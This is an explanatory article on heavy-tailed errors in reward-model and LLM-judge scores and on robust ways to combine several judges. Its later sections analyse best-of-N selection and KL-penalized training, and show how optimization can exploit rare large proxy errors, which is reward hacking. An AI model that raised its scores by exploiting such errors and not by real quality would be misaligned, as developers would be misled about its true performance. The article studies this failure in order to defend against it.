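# Heavy-tailed errors in proxy scores, and combining proxies by median, trimmed mean, median-of-means or minimum

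## Proxy scores, their errors and ways to combine them

A proxy is a measurable score that people use in place of something they care about but cannot measure. For example, developers of language models want accurate and helpful answers, but they cannot measure helpfulness directly, so they use scores from substitutes such as reward models and language-model judges. A reward model is a neural network that learns, from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, to give the better answer a higher number. A language-model judge is a second language model that takes a question, an answer and grading instructions, and returns a score. Because each substitute has its own faults, developers often combine several scores into one, which they use to select answers or to train a model. The combining rule matters most when a proxy is nearly right almost all the time but occasionally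 wrong by an enormous amount.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a sentence quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down once people use it to control something. This is now called Goodhart's law, and most people know it in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) adopts: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, a judge's scores may track quality well across ordinary answers. But when a developer picks answers for their high scores, those answers rank highly partly because of the judge's mistakes, and the scores track quality less well among them.

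*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) relates the strength of Goodhart's law to the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. If the gap follows a normal distribution, the correlation between measure and goal fades only very slowly as optimization proceeds, but if it follows a power law, the correlation can turn negative.

### True value, score and error

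Take a developer who asks a model for 20 answers to one question. Five language-model judges score every answer from 0 to 10, a rule turns the five scores into one, and the developer keeps the answer that comes out on top. The 20 answers are the candidates, and each judge is a proxy. The true value of a candidate is the score it deserves, which nobody observes. The aggregator is the rule that turns several scores for one candidate into one score. For each judge and each candidate,

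score = true value + error,

so the error is the score minus the true value. A positive error overrates the candidate and a negative error underrates it.

The equation, which Kwa and colleagues write as U = V + X, holds for any score, so any conclusions drawn from it depend on what one assumes about the error X. Several of their results require X to be independent of the true value V, a condition that real reward models seem to violate. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's error into random noise and a bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, also separate out an offset that a judge adds to every answer to the same question. If the aggregator is an average, an offset shifts all candidates equally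 and cannot change which of them wins, but it can change the winner under the median or minimum. For example, a judge that marks every answer down by three points will repeatedly supply the minimum.

A judge's score can be wrong for reasons other than its opinion of the answer. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) defines a judge as a language model, a rubric, and a parser, the program that extracts numbers from the model's text. The parser typically returns zero if the text is malformed, and it can also return a number outside the scale, such as 60 on a ten-point scale. A sycophantic judge rates nearly everything close to the maximum.

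### Two ways of optimizing

The example above uses best-of-N with N equal to 20. The developer draws N candidates from a fixed model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) evaluate this procedure by the expected true value of the selected candidate and study how it changes as N grows. Increasing N requires only generating and scoring more candidates.

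Reinforcement learning changes the model. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, and a penalty charges the model for moving away from its starting point. In the form that Kwa and colleagues use, the developer looks for the model that maximizes

expected proxy score − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(P‖Q) is the sum, over all outputs x, of P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows when the new model, P, often produces outputs that the starting model, Q, rarely would. Suppose training raises the frequency of one kind of answer from 1% to 10% and shrinks everything else in proportion. The divergence is then 0.10·log(10) + 0.90·log(0.90/0.99), or about 0.14. The penalty is β times the divergence, so at β = 10 the shift is worthwhile only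 if it raises the expected score by more than 1.4 points.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the KL penalty is used because a model that maximizes only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it the most popular safeguard of its type, present in most implementations as of 2026. Both methods push toward high scores, including those that are high only because of errors in a proxy.

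### Tails, and which averages exist

The tails of an error distribution are its far ends, with large overratings in the upper tail and large underratings in the lower tail. Tails differ in how quickly the chance of an error above x falls as x grows. The table compares this for three distributions, each scaled so that errors exceed 10 points exactly 1% of the time.

| Error curve | Above 10 | Above 20 | Above 40 | Above 100 |
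|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 100 | 1 in 610,000 | about 1 in 10^20 | practically never |
| Laplace | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 12.5 million | about 1 in 2·10^17 |
| Power law, exponent 1.5 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 283 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 3,162 |

The normal curve is bell-shaped, and its tail falls faster the further out one goes. Bodik and Thams (2026) point out in *Extreme proxies for causal identification* that even a million normal observations are unlikely to include one more than five standard deviations above the mean. The Laplace curve has a sharp peak with an exponential decline on either side, and here every further 10 points divide the chance by 50. Under the power law, doubling x divides the chance by about 2.8, whether x goes from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

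A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, the chance of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(tx), must grow without limit as x increases, for every positive t. The Laplace distribution narrowly fails this test because its tail is itself exponential. Power laws pass, as does the lognormal distribution, which is not a power law.

In a power-law tail the chance of exceeding x is x^(−α), times a factor that hardly changes when x doubles. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. It also settles which averages exist. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, state the rule for the Pareto distribution, the pure power law: the average of the n-th power is infinite exactly when α is n or less. Three cases follow:

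- With α above 2, both the mean and the variance are finite.
- With α above 1 and up to 2, the mean is finite and the variance infinite.
- With α at 1 or below, there is no finite mean.

If an error can be extreme in both directions, a tail index of 1 or less can leave its mean undefined, as with the Cauchy distribution, whose index is 1. Student's t-distribution is convenient for testing in simulations because its tail index equals its degrees of freedom. Normal and Laplace errors have finite moments of every order.

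A judge confined to a scale from 0 to 10 can never err by more than 10 points, so all its averages are finite. Kwa and colleagues concede the same for any model with a finite set of inputs, but they still treat errors as heavy-tailed in effect when the errors reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits them over the range they cover. Chen and Wang defend the practice in finance on similar grounds, since infinite-mean curves fit some losses better than the alternatives even though the world holds a finite amount of money. The estimates they collect include indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber attacks and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses. Low indices therefore occur in practice, but these estimates are not evidence about reward models or judges, whose errors need to be measured separately.

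### Five aggregators

Suppose the five judges score one answer 6, 7, 7, 8 and 60.

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by five, which gives 17.6. The median is the middle score when they are sorted, here 7. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of scores from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end leaves 7, 7 and 8, which average 7.33. The minimum is the lowest score, 6. If the last judge had returned 600 instead of 60, the mean would have risen to 125.6 and the other three results would not have changed.

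The breakdown point measures this kind of resistance as the smallest share of arbitrarily wrong scores that can push an aggregator's output without limit. For five scores, it is one fifth for the mean, two fifths for the trimmed mean with one score dropped at each end, and three fifths for the median. The minimum also has a breakdown point of one fifth, because a single very low score can pull it down without limit, although pushing it up without limit takes all five. The breakdown point does not distinguish between these directions, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who keeps the highest-scoring candidate.

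Median-of-means needs a longer list of scores. It splits the scores into groups of roughly equal size, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. For example, nine scores might be split into the groups (4, 8, 9), (7, 8, 60) and (8, 9, 10). The group averages are 7, 25 and 9, and their median is 9. The plain mean of the nine scores is 13.67 and the plain median is 8. The grouping affects the result. If the same nine scores are grouped in ascending order, the averages are 6.33, 8.33 and 26.33, and their median is 8.33.

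Statisticians developed these rules to estimate the mean of one distribution from many independent draws, and Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) survey them for that purpose in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*. The rules' guarantees do not carry over without further argument when a developer combines scores from a panel of perhaps five judges with different habits, then searches for the candidate with the highest combined score. Definitions of the trimmed mean also differ. Lugosi and Mendelson's version removes the same share of scores from the top and the bottom, whereas Acharya and colleagues describe one that discards the scores furthest from the mean, which may all lie on one side. Anyone judging an existing system should check which version its code uses.

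### A running example

Five proxies score each candidate on an open-ended scale, as reward models do. Their errors are independent of one another, and each proxy overrates a candidate by more than x points with probability

0.01 · (10/x)^1.5, for x of at least 10.

Under the power law in the table above, one score in a hundred is more than 10 points too high. Among those scores, the median error is about 16 points, but the mean is 30 because a few errors are far larger. The chance that at least one of the five proxies overrates a given candidate by more than 10 points is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%.

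With an index of 1.5, the error has a finite mean but an infinite variance. Errors above 10 points add only 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 points to the mean. The variance depends on the average squared error, to which errors between 10 and some limit M contribute 0.95·(√M − √10). This contribution is about 6 when M is 100, 92 when M is 10,000 and 946 when M is a million. It grows without limit as M increases, so a variance computed from a sample mainly reflects the largest error in that sample.

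The formula covers only overrating. Large underratings are negligible in the example, except in variants that give the lower tail the same shape. The exponent 1.5 is illustrative. Independence is an idealization, because Acharya and colleagues report that correlations between judges typically lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

### Three questions that decide the choice

If the tail index of the errors is above 2, averaging more independent proxies reduces the variance of the combined error. If the index is 2 or below, the tail is heavy enough that the variance is not finite, and averaging can fail to reduce the error.

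The tail index alone does not show whether extreme errors are positive or negative. *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* (2026) adds a pair of tail-balance parameters, which give the share of extreme values on each side. In the running example, the positive share is 1 and the negative share is 0. Real judges can also err by scoring too low. On the multilingual part of one benchmark, the smallest judge in Acharya and colleagues' panel produced output that the parser could not read 33% of the time, and each such failure was recorded as a zero. If five judges return 0, 7, 7, 8 and 8, the median is still 7 and the trimmed mean is 7.33, but the minimum is 0, which ranks a good answer below a mediocre one.

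Taking the mean, median, trimmed mean or minimum of several proxies does not remove an error that they all share. Afrin and Shihab model each judge's error as a common part plus an individual part. Suppose an answer contains a phrase that earns 50 undeserved points from every judge, so that scores of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8 become 56, 57, 57, 58 and 58. The mean, median, trimmed mean and minimum all rise by exactly 50. The relevant quantity is tail dependence, the chance that one proxy makes an extreme error given that another does. Ordinary correlation can be low even when tail dependence is high, because two judges may disagree about most answers and still fail together on the same rare one.

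## Why averaging fails when errors have infinite variance

People average several proxies because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose n proxies have independent errors, each with mean zero and variance σ². The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of the n errors has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n. Its typical error is the square root of that, σ/√n. Averaging four proxies therefore halves the typical error, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. If the errors have a nonzero mean, averaging reduces the scatter around that mean but doesn't change the mean.

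The argument depends on adding the variances of the errors. If σ² is infinite, this step shows only that the average has infinite variance too. The average could still be much better than a single proxy or no better at all, so comparing them requires looking at the tail directly.

### One large error causes most large averages

When the average of five proxies is very wrong, the cause is almost always a large error in a single proxy. For the average error to exceed 200 points, the five errors must add up to more than 1,000. In the running example, the chance that one of the five proxies errs by more than 1,000 points is about 5 × 0.01 × (10/1,000)^1.5, or 1 in 20,000. Two errors of more than 500 points each would also be enough, but they occur together on only about 1 candidate in 125 million.

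For normal errors, by contrast, the chance of an error above y falls roughly as e^(−y²/2σ²), so two errors of y/2 are far more likely than one error of y. A large sum then comes from many moderate errors in the same direction, which becomes less likely with every proxy added. Exponential tails are the borderline case, because the chances of one error of y and of two errors of y/2 fall at the same exponential rate.

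According to *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011), a large sum of independent draws from a suitable heavy-tailed distribution is about as likely as a large maximum among them. Probabilists call this the principle of one large jump. It also covers some Weibull distributions, whose tails fall faster than any power law. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) includes these distributions and checks the principle numerically by comparing sums with their largest terms.

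For a power law with index above 1, Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, give the standard formula:

P(average exceeds its mean by more than x) ≈ n · P(one error exceeds nx).

If one error exceeds x with probability c·x^(−α), the right-hand side is n·c·(nx)^(−α), which equals n^(1−α) · c·x^(−α). Averaging therefore multiplies the chance of an extreme error by n^(1−α) but leaves the tail index α unchanged.

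In the running example, n is 5 and α is 1.5, so the multiplier is 5^(−0.5), or 0.447. A single proxy has a 1% chance of overrating a candidate by more than 10 points, and the average of five has about a 0.45% chance. When the average is that far off, one proxy is nearly always more than 50 points too high. Pairs of smaller errors that together pass 50 points add only about 0.01 percentage points. The table compares this with normal errors that also have a 1% chance of exceeding 10 points.

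| Overrating of more than | One proxy | Average of five | Average of five, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 in 100 | 1 in 224 | 1 in 10 million |
| 20 points | 1 in 283 | 1 in 632 | practically never |
| 100 points | 1 in 3,162 | 1 in 7,071 | practically never |

Averaging five proxies roughly halves the number of large overratings at every level. With normal errors it would all but abolish them.

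These figures assume that the proxies' errors are independent. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines how dependent the errors can be before the principle fails. In the extreme case, all five proxies make the same error, and the average is too high by 10 points exactly as often as a single proxy is.

### How slowly the typical error shrinks

The largest of n errors is usually near the level that about one of them exceeds. If the probability that an error exceeds x falls as x^(−α), this level solves n·x^(−α) = 1, so it grows as n^(1/α). When α is below 2, the sum of the errors (less its mean, if it has one) is of the same order as the largest error. Dividing by n shows that the average's typical error scales as n^(1/α − 1).

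For one family of distributions the relation is exact. A distribution is stable if a sum of independent draws from it has the same shape as a single draw, apart from a shift and a change of scale. The calculation uses the characteristic function, the mean of e^(iθX), which determines a distribution and multiplies when independent variables are added. As Chen and Wang set out, a symmetric stable distribution with index α has the characteristic function exp(−|θ|^α). For the average of n draws, each draw contributes the same function evaluated at θ/n, and the product is

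exp(−n·|θ/n|^α) = exp(−|n^(1/α − 1)·θ|^α).

This is the characteristic function of a single error multiplied by n^(1/α − 1). Errors with other power-law distributions follow the rule approximately when n is large, because their sums approach a stable distribution, just as sums of finite-variance errors approach a normal distribution.

The next table applies both formulas to a panel of five.

| Tail index | Typical error, relative to one proxy | Chance of an extreme error, relative to one proxy | Proxies needed to halve the typical error |
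|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 8 |
| 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 64 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no number is enough |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 1.38 | more proxies increase it |

At a tail index of 1.5, halving the typical error takes eight proxies, compared with four if the variance were finite. Cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 proxies instead of 100. (At an index of exactly 2, the rate is slower than 1/√n by a logarithmic factor.) For a panel of five, the typical error is only moderately worse than it would be with finite variance, at 0.58 rather than 0.45 times a single proxy's. The greater loss is in the extreme errors, which averaging hardly makes rarer.

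The stable-law argument describes large n, but a bound by Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, holds for any n. Let v be the mean of |error − mean|^(1+ε), for some ε between 0 and 1. The chance that the average exceeds its mean by more than η is at most 3v/(n^ε·η^(1+ε)). For a fixed chance, η shrinks as n^(−ε/(1+ε)), which is the stable-law rate with α = 1 + ε. Bubeck and colleagues use a distribution that is almost always zero and otherwise takes one large value to show that only the constant in the bound could be improved.

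Replacing the average would not remove the slow rate in general. Lugosi and Mendelson give a matching lower bound, which shows that no method of estimating a mean can shrink its error faster with n for every distribution of this kind, although median-of-means makes large misses much rarer. If the errors are symmetric around zero, a rule such as the median can do better, because the center of a symmetric distribution is easier to estimate than the mean of an unknown distribution that may be lopsided.

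When the tail index α is 1, the exponent 1/α − 1 is zero, so averaging does not reduce the errors. The average of n independent Cauchy errors has exactly the same distribution as one of them. If a thousand judges have such errors, their average score is off by more than 10 points as often as a single judge's score is. Averaging divides each judge's error by a thousand, but a thousand judges also have a thousand chances of making an error a thousand times as large, and with Cauchy tails the two effects cancel.

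### When averaging makes errors worse

When the tail index is below 1, a panel of n proxies is more likely than a single proxy to include a very large error, and dividing by n does not shrink that error enough to compensate. If the errors are all overratings, their mean is infinite and, as Chen and Wang point out, the average grows without limit as the number of draws increases.

Most of the research on this comes from insurance and finance, where the errors are losses and averaging corresponds to sharing risks. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves that, for independent losses from one Pareto distribution with an index of 1 or less, a weighted average of the losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given threshold above the minimum loss, so pooling would not benefit anyone who prefers smaller losses.

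The proof is short for two errors with an index of 1. Let each error be at least 1 and exceed y with probability 1/y, and write d for 2x − 1. The average is at least x whenever either error is at least d, because the other is at least 1. The second error is at least d with probability 1/d, and the first is at least d while the second is below d with probability (1/d)·(1 − 1/d). The total is 2/d − 1/d², which is greater than 1/x, the probability for a single error, whenever x is above 1. For x = 5, a single error reaches the threshold 20% of the time, and the average reaches it at least 21.0% of the time by this bound. The exact figure for the average is 24.4%.

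A proxy that is nearly right most of the time rarely makes a large error, so its errors do not look like a Pareto distribution. Chen and colleagues also cover this case, using losses that are zero unless a rare event triggers them. The result still holds, whether the same event triggers all the losses or each has its own. If the running example had an index of 0.8 instead of 1.5, with everything else unchanged, one proxy would still be more than 10 points too high 1% of the time, but the average of five would be too high by that much about 1.4% of the time.

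Unequal weights help only by bringing the average closer to a single proxy. According to *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024), spreading the weight more evenly makes the combined loss larger when the tail index is 1 or below. The plain mean is therefore the worst weighting, and putting all the weight on one proxy is the best. When the index is above 1, spreading the weight has the usual effect of making the combined loss less variable.

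Economists had found parts of this pattern earlier. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) recounts that Ibragimov proved the result in 2005 for one-sided stable distributions with infinite mean. In 2009 he treated symmetric distributions built from stable ones, which suit proxies whose scores are as likely to be far too low as far too high. Chen and colleagues report that the average is then more likely than a single draw to lie above any positive threshold and more likely to lie below any negative one, so averaging spreads the errors out further in both directions.

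The claim about every threshold cannot extend to errors with a finite mean. The average has the same mean as a single error, but a variable that exceeded every threshold at least as often, and some more often, would have a higher mean. An infinite mean does not guarantee the property either. Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, show that two distributions can share the same far tail while only one of them has it. Averaging may well reduce the ordinary small errors that a proxy makes in both directions. But if the errors follow a power law with an index α below 1, averaging makes sufficiently large errors more frequent, by a factor of about n^(1−α).

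It is unclear how much this effect matters in practice. *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) analyzes the same effect and notes that such catastrophic models may not be practically relevant. However, Chen and Wang's estimates include tail indices below 1 for cyber and earthquake losses.

### Finite variance with a heavy tail

When the index is above 2, the variance is finite and the typical error of the average shrinks as σ/√n. The central limit theorem guarantees that the average's error is normally distributed only in the limit of many proxies. For a small panel, the rare large errors of the average can be far larger than they would be under a normal distribution.

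Chebyshev's inequality gives a guarantee for any distribution with finite variance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average lies within σ/√(nδ) of its mean. When the errors are normal, the distance is at most σ·√(2·log(2/δ)/n). The two are close for common errors and far apart for rare ones:

| Chance of a larger miss (δ) | Distance for normal errors, in units of σ/√n | Distance guaranteed by Chebyshev, in units of σ/√n |
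|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9 | 31.6 |
| 1 in a million | 5.4 | 1,000 |

Lugosi and Mendelson describe Chebyshev's inequality as essentially the best guarantee available for the average when only the variance is known. They rely on a lower bound from Catoni's *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010), which shows that for any number of draws n and any small δ, some distribution with variance σ² makes the average miss the true mean by almost σ/√(nδ) with probability at least δ.

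A distribution with three values can reach Catoni's bound. Suppose five judges are each exactly right 99.64% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be 50 points too high or too low. Each judge's error has a standard deviation of 3 points, so the average has a standard deviation of 1.34. If one judge overrates a candidate by 50 points, the average rises by 10, and this happens on about 0.9% of candidates. Under a normal curve with the same standard deviation, the average would be at least 10 points too high about once in 20 trillion candidates.

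Catoni's distribution is a worst case that changes with n and δ. He notes that for one fixed distribution, the average's weakness fades as the number of draws grows. He also studied errors with finite kurtosis, which for a power law means an index above 4. In that case the average's error follows a normal curve up to a confidence level of about 1 − 1/n and has a long tail beyond it. With five proxies that level is 80%, so even in this favourable case the normal curve is a rough guide to everyday errors and a poor one to rare errors.

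The single-large-error formula leads to the same conclusion for a fixed distribution. If the running example had an index of 3, the average of five would be more than 10 points too high roughly 0.04% of the time. That is much lower than 0.45%, but still thousands of times the 1 in 10 million for normal errors. Such deviations hurt most when someone estimates many means at once (Lugosi, *Mean estimation*), as a developer does when scoring thousands of candidates.

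### Scores with a limited range

Real scores have limits, so their errors always have finite variance. That alone does little to make averaging reliable, as the three-value example shows, where no judge ever errs by more than 50 points. A limit helps only if it is low enough to reduce the errors that move the average.

Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010), in *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world*, worked out when errors with a power-law tail still behave as heavy-tailed after the tail is cut off at M. They let M rise with the number of draws n. The result depends on n·P(error > M), the expected number of draws that reach the cut-off. If this number goes to zero, sums of the errors approach the same stable distribution as without a cut-off. If it goes to infinity, the sums approach a normal distribution, and the errors no longer behave as heavy-tailed.

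The theorem concerns large n, but one step of its proof applies to a panel of any size. The cut-off can change the sum only if at least one draw reaches it, and the chance of that is at most n·P(error > M). If no error in the running example can exceed 100 points, the chance that any of the five proxies reaches this limit is at most 5 × 0.01 × (10/100)^1.5, or 0.16%, so the limit leaves the average unchanged for at least 99.8% of candidates. The average is still more than 10 points too high about 0.45% of the time, as it was without the limit, because a single error of 50 points is enough to raise the average of five proxies by 10. A panel would need about 3,000 proxies before one of them could be expected to reach the limit on a typical candidate.

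Limiting errors to 40 points would help, because no single proxy could then raise the average by more than 8. If errors cannot exceed R points, one proxy can move the average by at most R/n. The ordinary scatter of the average is s/√n, where s is the ordinary spread of one proxy's errors, so the largest shift is R/(s·√n) times the ordinary scatter. For five judges on a scale from 0 to 10 with an ordinary spread of 1 point, one error of 10 points moves the average by 2 points, about 4.5 times its ordinary scatter. With a hundred such judges, the same error would move the average by 0.1 points, which equals the ordinary scatter. The limits of the scale do not protect against parsing faults that return scores outside it.

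## How selecting for high scores finds the largest errors

In the running example, the average of five proxies is more than 10 points too high for about 0.45% of candidates. That risk is small when estimating one candidate's value. But a developer who scores 1,000 candidates and keeps the top one can expect about 4.5 of them to be overrated by that much. The chance that the pool contains at least one such candidate is 99%, compared with 36% for 100 candidates and 8.6% for 20. If the candidates' true values differ by only a few points, the developer will usually keep one of the overrated candidates.

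Under a power law, the largest error among N candidates grows as N^(1/α), just as it does among n proxies. If α is 1.5, having ten times as many candidates makes the largest error 4.6 times as large. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, solving e^(−y²/2σ²) = 1/N gives y = σ·√(2·log N), which hardly grows as N increases. The table shows, in points, the error that one candidate in N exceeds. As before, each proxy with normal errors has a 1% chance of overrating a candidate by more than 10 points.

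| Candidates | One proxy | Average of five | Average of five, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46 | 27 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 215 | 126 | 7.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,642 | 2,714 | 9.1 |

Averaging five proxies lowers the power-law levels by a factor of 0.58. Drawing 2.2 times as many candidates cancels that gain.

Gui and colleagues express the effect of selection in one formula. Let Q(u) be the mean true value of candidates whose score beats a share u of all candidates. The expected true value of the best-of-N winner is then

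V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, taken over u from 0 to 1.

The weight N·u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1. With 1,000 candidates, the winner comes from the top 0.1% of scores 63% of the time, so the proxy's accuracy on ordinary candidates has little effect on the result. Because the formula uses only ranks, taking the logarithm of the combined score, or applying any other order-preserving function, does not change which candidate wins.

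### Three outcomes when errors are independent

The effect of increasing N depends on how much a very high score reveals about true value. Suppose half the candidates are good and half are bad, and good ones are worth 5 points more. A candidate that scores 40 points above the true value of a bad one is either bad with an error of 40 or good with an error of 35. If errors are independent of true value, the odds that it is good are p(35)/p(40), where p is the density of the errors. The logarithm of these odds is log p(35) − log p(40), so the odds depend on how steeply log p falls between 35 and 40.

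The three error curves differ in how this slope changes as the error t grows. For normal errors, log p falls at the rate t/σ², so the slope keeps steepening. For Laplace errors with scale b, the rate is always 1/b. For a power law, it is (α + 1)/t, which shrinks toward zero. The next table shows the chance that the candidate is good, for curves on which 1% of errors exceed 10 points.

| Score above a bad candidate's value | Normal | Laplace | Power law, index 1.5 |
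|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1% | 88% | 67% |
| 40 | 99.996% | 88% | 58% |
| 100 | practically certain | 88% | 53% |

Under the power law, a score of 100 is almost no evidence about the true value, because an error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 95.

Gui and colleagues prove the general result for any true value V that lies between fixed limits and any independent error whose slope approaches a limit λ. As N grows, the expected true value of the winner approaches

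m(λ) = E[V·e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

- Normal errors have an infinite λ, and selection approaches the best possible value.
- Laplace errors have λ = 1/b, and selection levels off between the average and the best value.
- Power-law errors have λ = 0, and the formula reduces to the plain mean of V, which is what a random draw would give.

The third outcome occurs with every power law, including those with finite variance, such as an index of 3 or 30, and with the lognormal distribution. Finite variance makes averaging more effective but does not make unlimited selection safe. Averaging power-law errors leaves the tail index unchanged, and taking their median gives a lighter tail that is still a power law, so neither method prevents this outcome.

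### When the decline begins

With heavy-tailed errors, best-of-N usually helps at first and then loses what it gained. Gui and colleagues show that for power-law errors with tail index α, the advantage over a random draw eventually shrinks as N^(−1/α), so it shrinks faster when the tails are heavier. They calculated the best N for candidates that are equally likely to be right or wrong, with errors from Student's t-distribution. It was 5 at a tail index of 1, 11 at an index of 3, and between 22 and 24 at an index of 5. The size of the errors hardly affected the best N, but it did affect how much selection could gain.

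In the simulations, the winner's true value had clearly fallen from its peak by 512 candidates, the largest number tested, when true values were bounded and the index was between 2.5 and 6. This happened at every correlation tested between score and true value. With an index of 30, the winner's true value was still rising at 512 candidates, although this case belongs to the same group under the theorem. When N is 512, N^(−1/α) is still 0.81 at an index of 30, but 0.08 at an index of 2.5.

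A rare fault can stay hidden until the pool of candidates is large. Suppose a proxy has normal errors except on a small share δ of candidates, where its errors follow a power law. As the pool grows, the winner's expected true value still ends up at that of a random draw. But in a pool of N candidates, the fault can change that expected value by at most N·δ times the range of true values. A fault that affects one candidate in 100,000 is therefore practically invisible in a trial with 100 candidates. This is why Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest pool tested.

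### Training against a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning responds to the size of the score as well as its rank. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the starting model and has a finite mean, there are models with an arbitrarily high expected score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. To construct one, they choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scores above it to c/t, where c is a constant. Because each of these scores is at least t, the mean rises by at least about c.

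In the running example, errors above t average 3t, so raising their frequency to 100/(3t) adds about 100 points to the mean score. The table shows how much selection this takes when the score is the average of five proxies.

| Errors made more frequent | Old frequency | New frequency | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 224,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.26 |
| Above 100,000 | 1 in 224 million | 1 in 3,000 | 0.0034 |
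| Above 10 million | 1 in 224 billion | 1 in 300,000 | 0.00004 |

The gain is 100 points in all three rows. With a penalty weight β of 10, the penalty subtracts 0.034 points in the second row. True value hardly changes, because the new model gives the same answers as before at least 96% of the time and the favored answers are no better than average.

The divergence is roughly (c/t)·log(1/P(X > t)). For a heavy tail, log(1/P(X > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. For an exponential tail, it grows as t/b, so the divergence stays near c/b however high the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that for a light-tailed quantity, if the divergence goes to zero, so does any change in the mean. Therefore, when true value is light-tailed and only the errors are heavy-tailed, the expected score can go to infinity while true value ends no higher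 than under the starting model. This part of their argument does not assume independence. They also show that a language model can implement the construction, because it builds an answer token by token and the score depends only on the finished text.

With light-tailed, independent errors, the penalty works as intended. The model that maximizes expected score minus β times the divergence multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), where U is the score. Since U is the true value V plus the error X, this factor is e^(V/β)·e^(X/β), and because V and X are independent, the second part doesn't affect the distribution of V. True values therefore shift upward, and Kwa and colleagues prove that their mean grows without limit as β approaches zero, if V has no upper limit. This requires error tails that fall faster than every exponential. For Laplace errors with scale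 b, the mean of e^(X/β) is infinite when β is b or less. For heavy-tailed errors it is infinite at every β, so no penalty weight gives the objective a maximum.

These theorems show that harmful models exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that in practice the score and the divergence would more likely both grow, which could still allow true value to rise. Training can also reinforce an error only after the model produces that error or something similar, and the starting model produces the errors in the second row about once in 224 million answers. The risk is greater when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, as some implementations do, because the model can then raise its score at no extra divergence by making its rare errors larger. A bounded score rules out unlimited gains of this kind, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues sampled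 looked mostly light-tailed.

### Keeping every candidate above a threshold

A developer might instead keep all candidates that score above some threshold and choose among them at random. Kwa and colleagues analyze this procedure too, for independent V and X, as the threshold t rises. If the error has a regular heavy tail, such as a power law or a lognormal, and the tail of V is lighter by more than a factor of t, then

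E[V | X + V ≥ t] approaches E[V].

The selected candidates are then no better on average than the whole pool, just as with best-of-N. This version allows V to be unbounded. If instead P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero, as it does for normal errors, the mean true value of the selected candidates grows without limit whenever V is unbounded above. For Laplace errors this ratio stays constant, so they meet neither condition.

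Under a power law, the better candidates can even have the lower scores among those selected. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* traces this to the average size of errors beyond a threshold. For a power law with index α above 1, candidates of true value g that score above m have a mean score of

m + (m − g)/(α − 1),

which falls as g rises. With an index of 1.5 and a threshold of 50, candidates worth 0 average 150 points and candidates worth 5 average only 140. The paper's theorem about negative correlation assumes finite variance, but this step needs only a finite mean.

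The same paper gives a rough guide to how selective one can safely be. If the correlation between score and true value is ρ and the errors follow a power law, keeping a smaller share of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99, that share is 14%, or about one in seven. For normal errors, the paper's corresponding limit is exp(−1/(2·(1/ρ² − 1))), which is about 2 in 100 billion at the same correlation. The power-law limit is derived for small errors and true values spread evenly over an interval, so it indicates only a rough scale.

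Heavy-tailed errors do little harm if true value has an even heavier tail. The paper shows that when both follow power laws and true value has the smaller index, the correlation between score and true value among the top candidates approaches 1. An extreme score then usually belongs to an extremely good candidate. Few developers can rely on this, because answers to a question rarely differ in value by a factor of thousands.

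### When errors depend on true value

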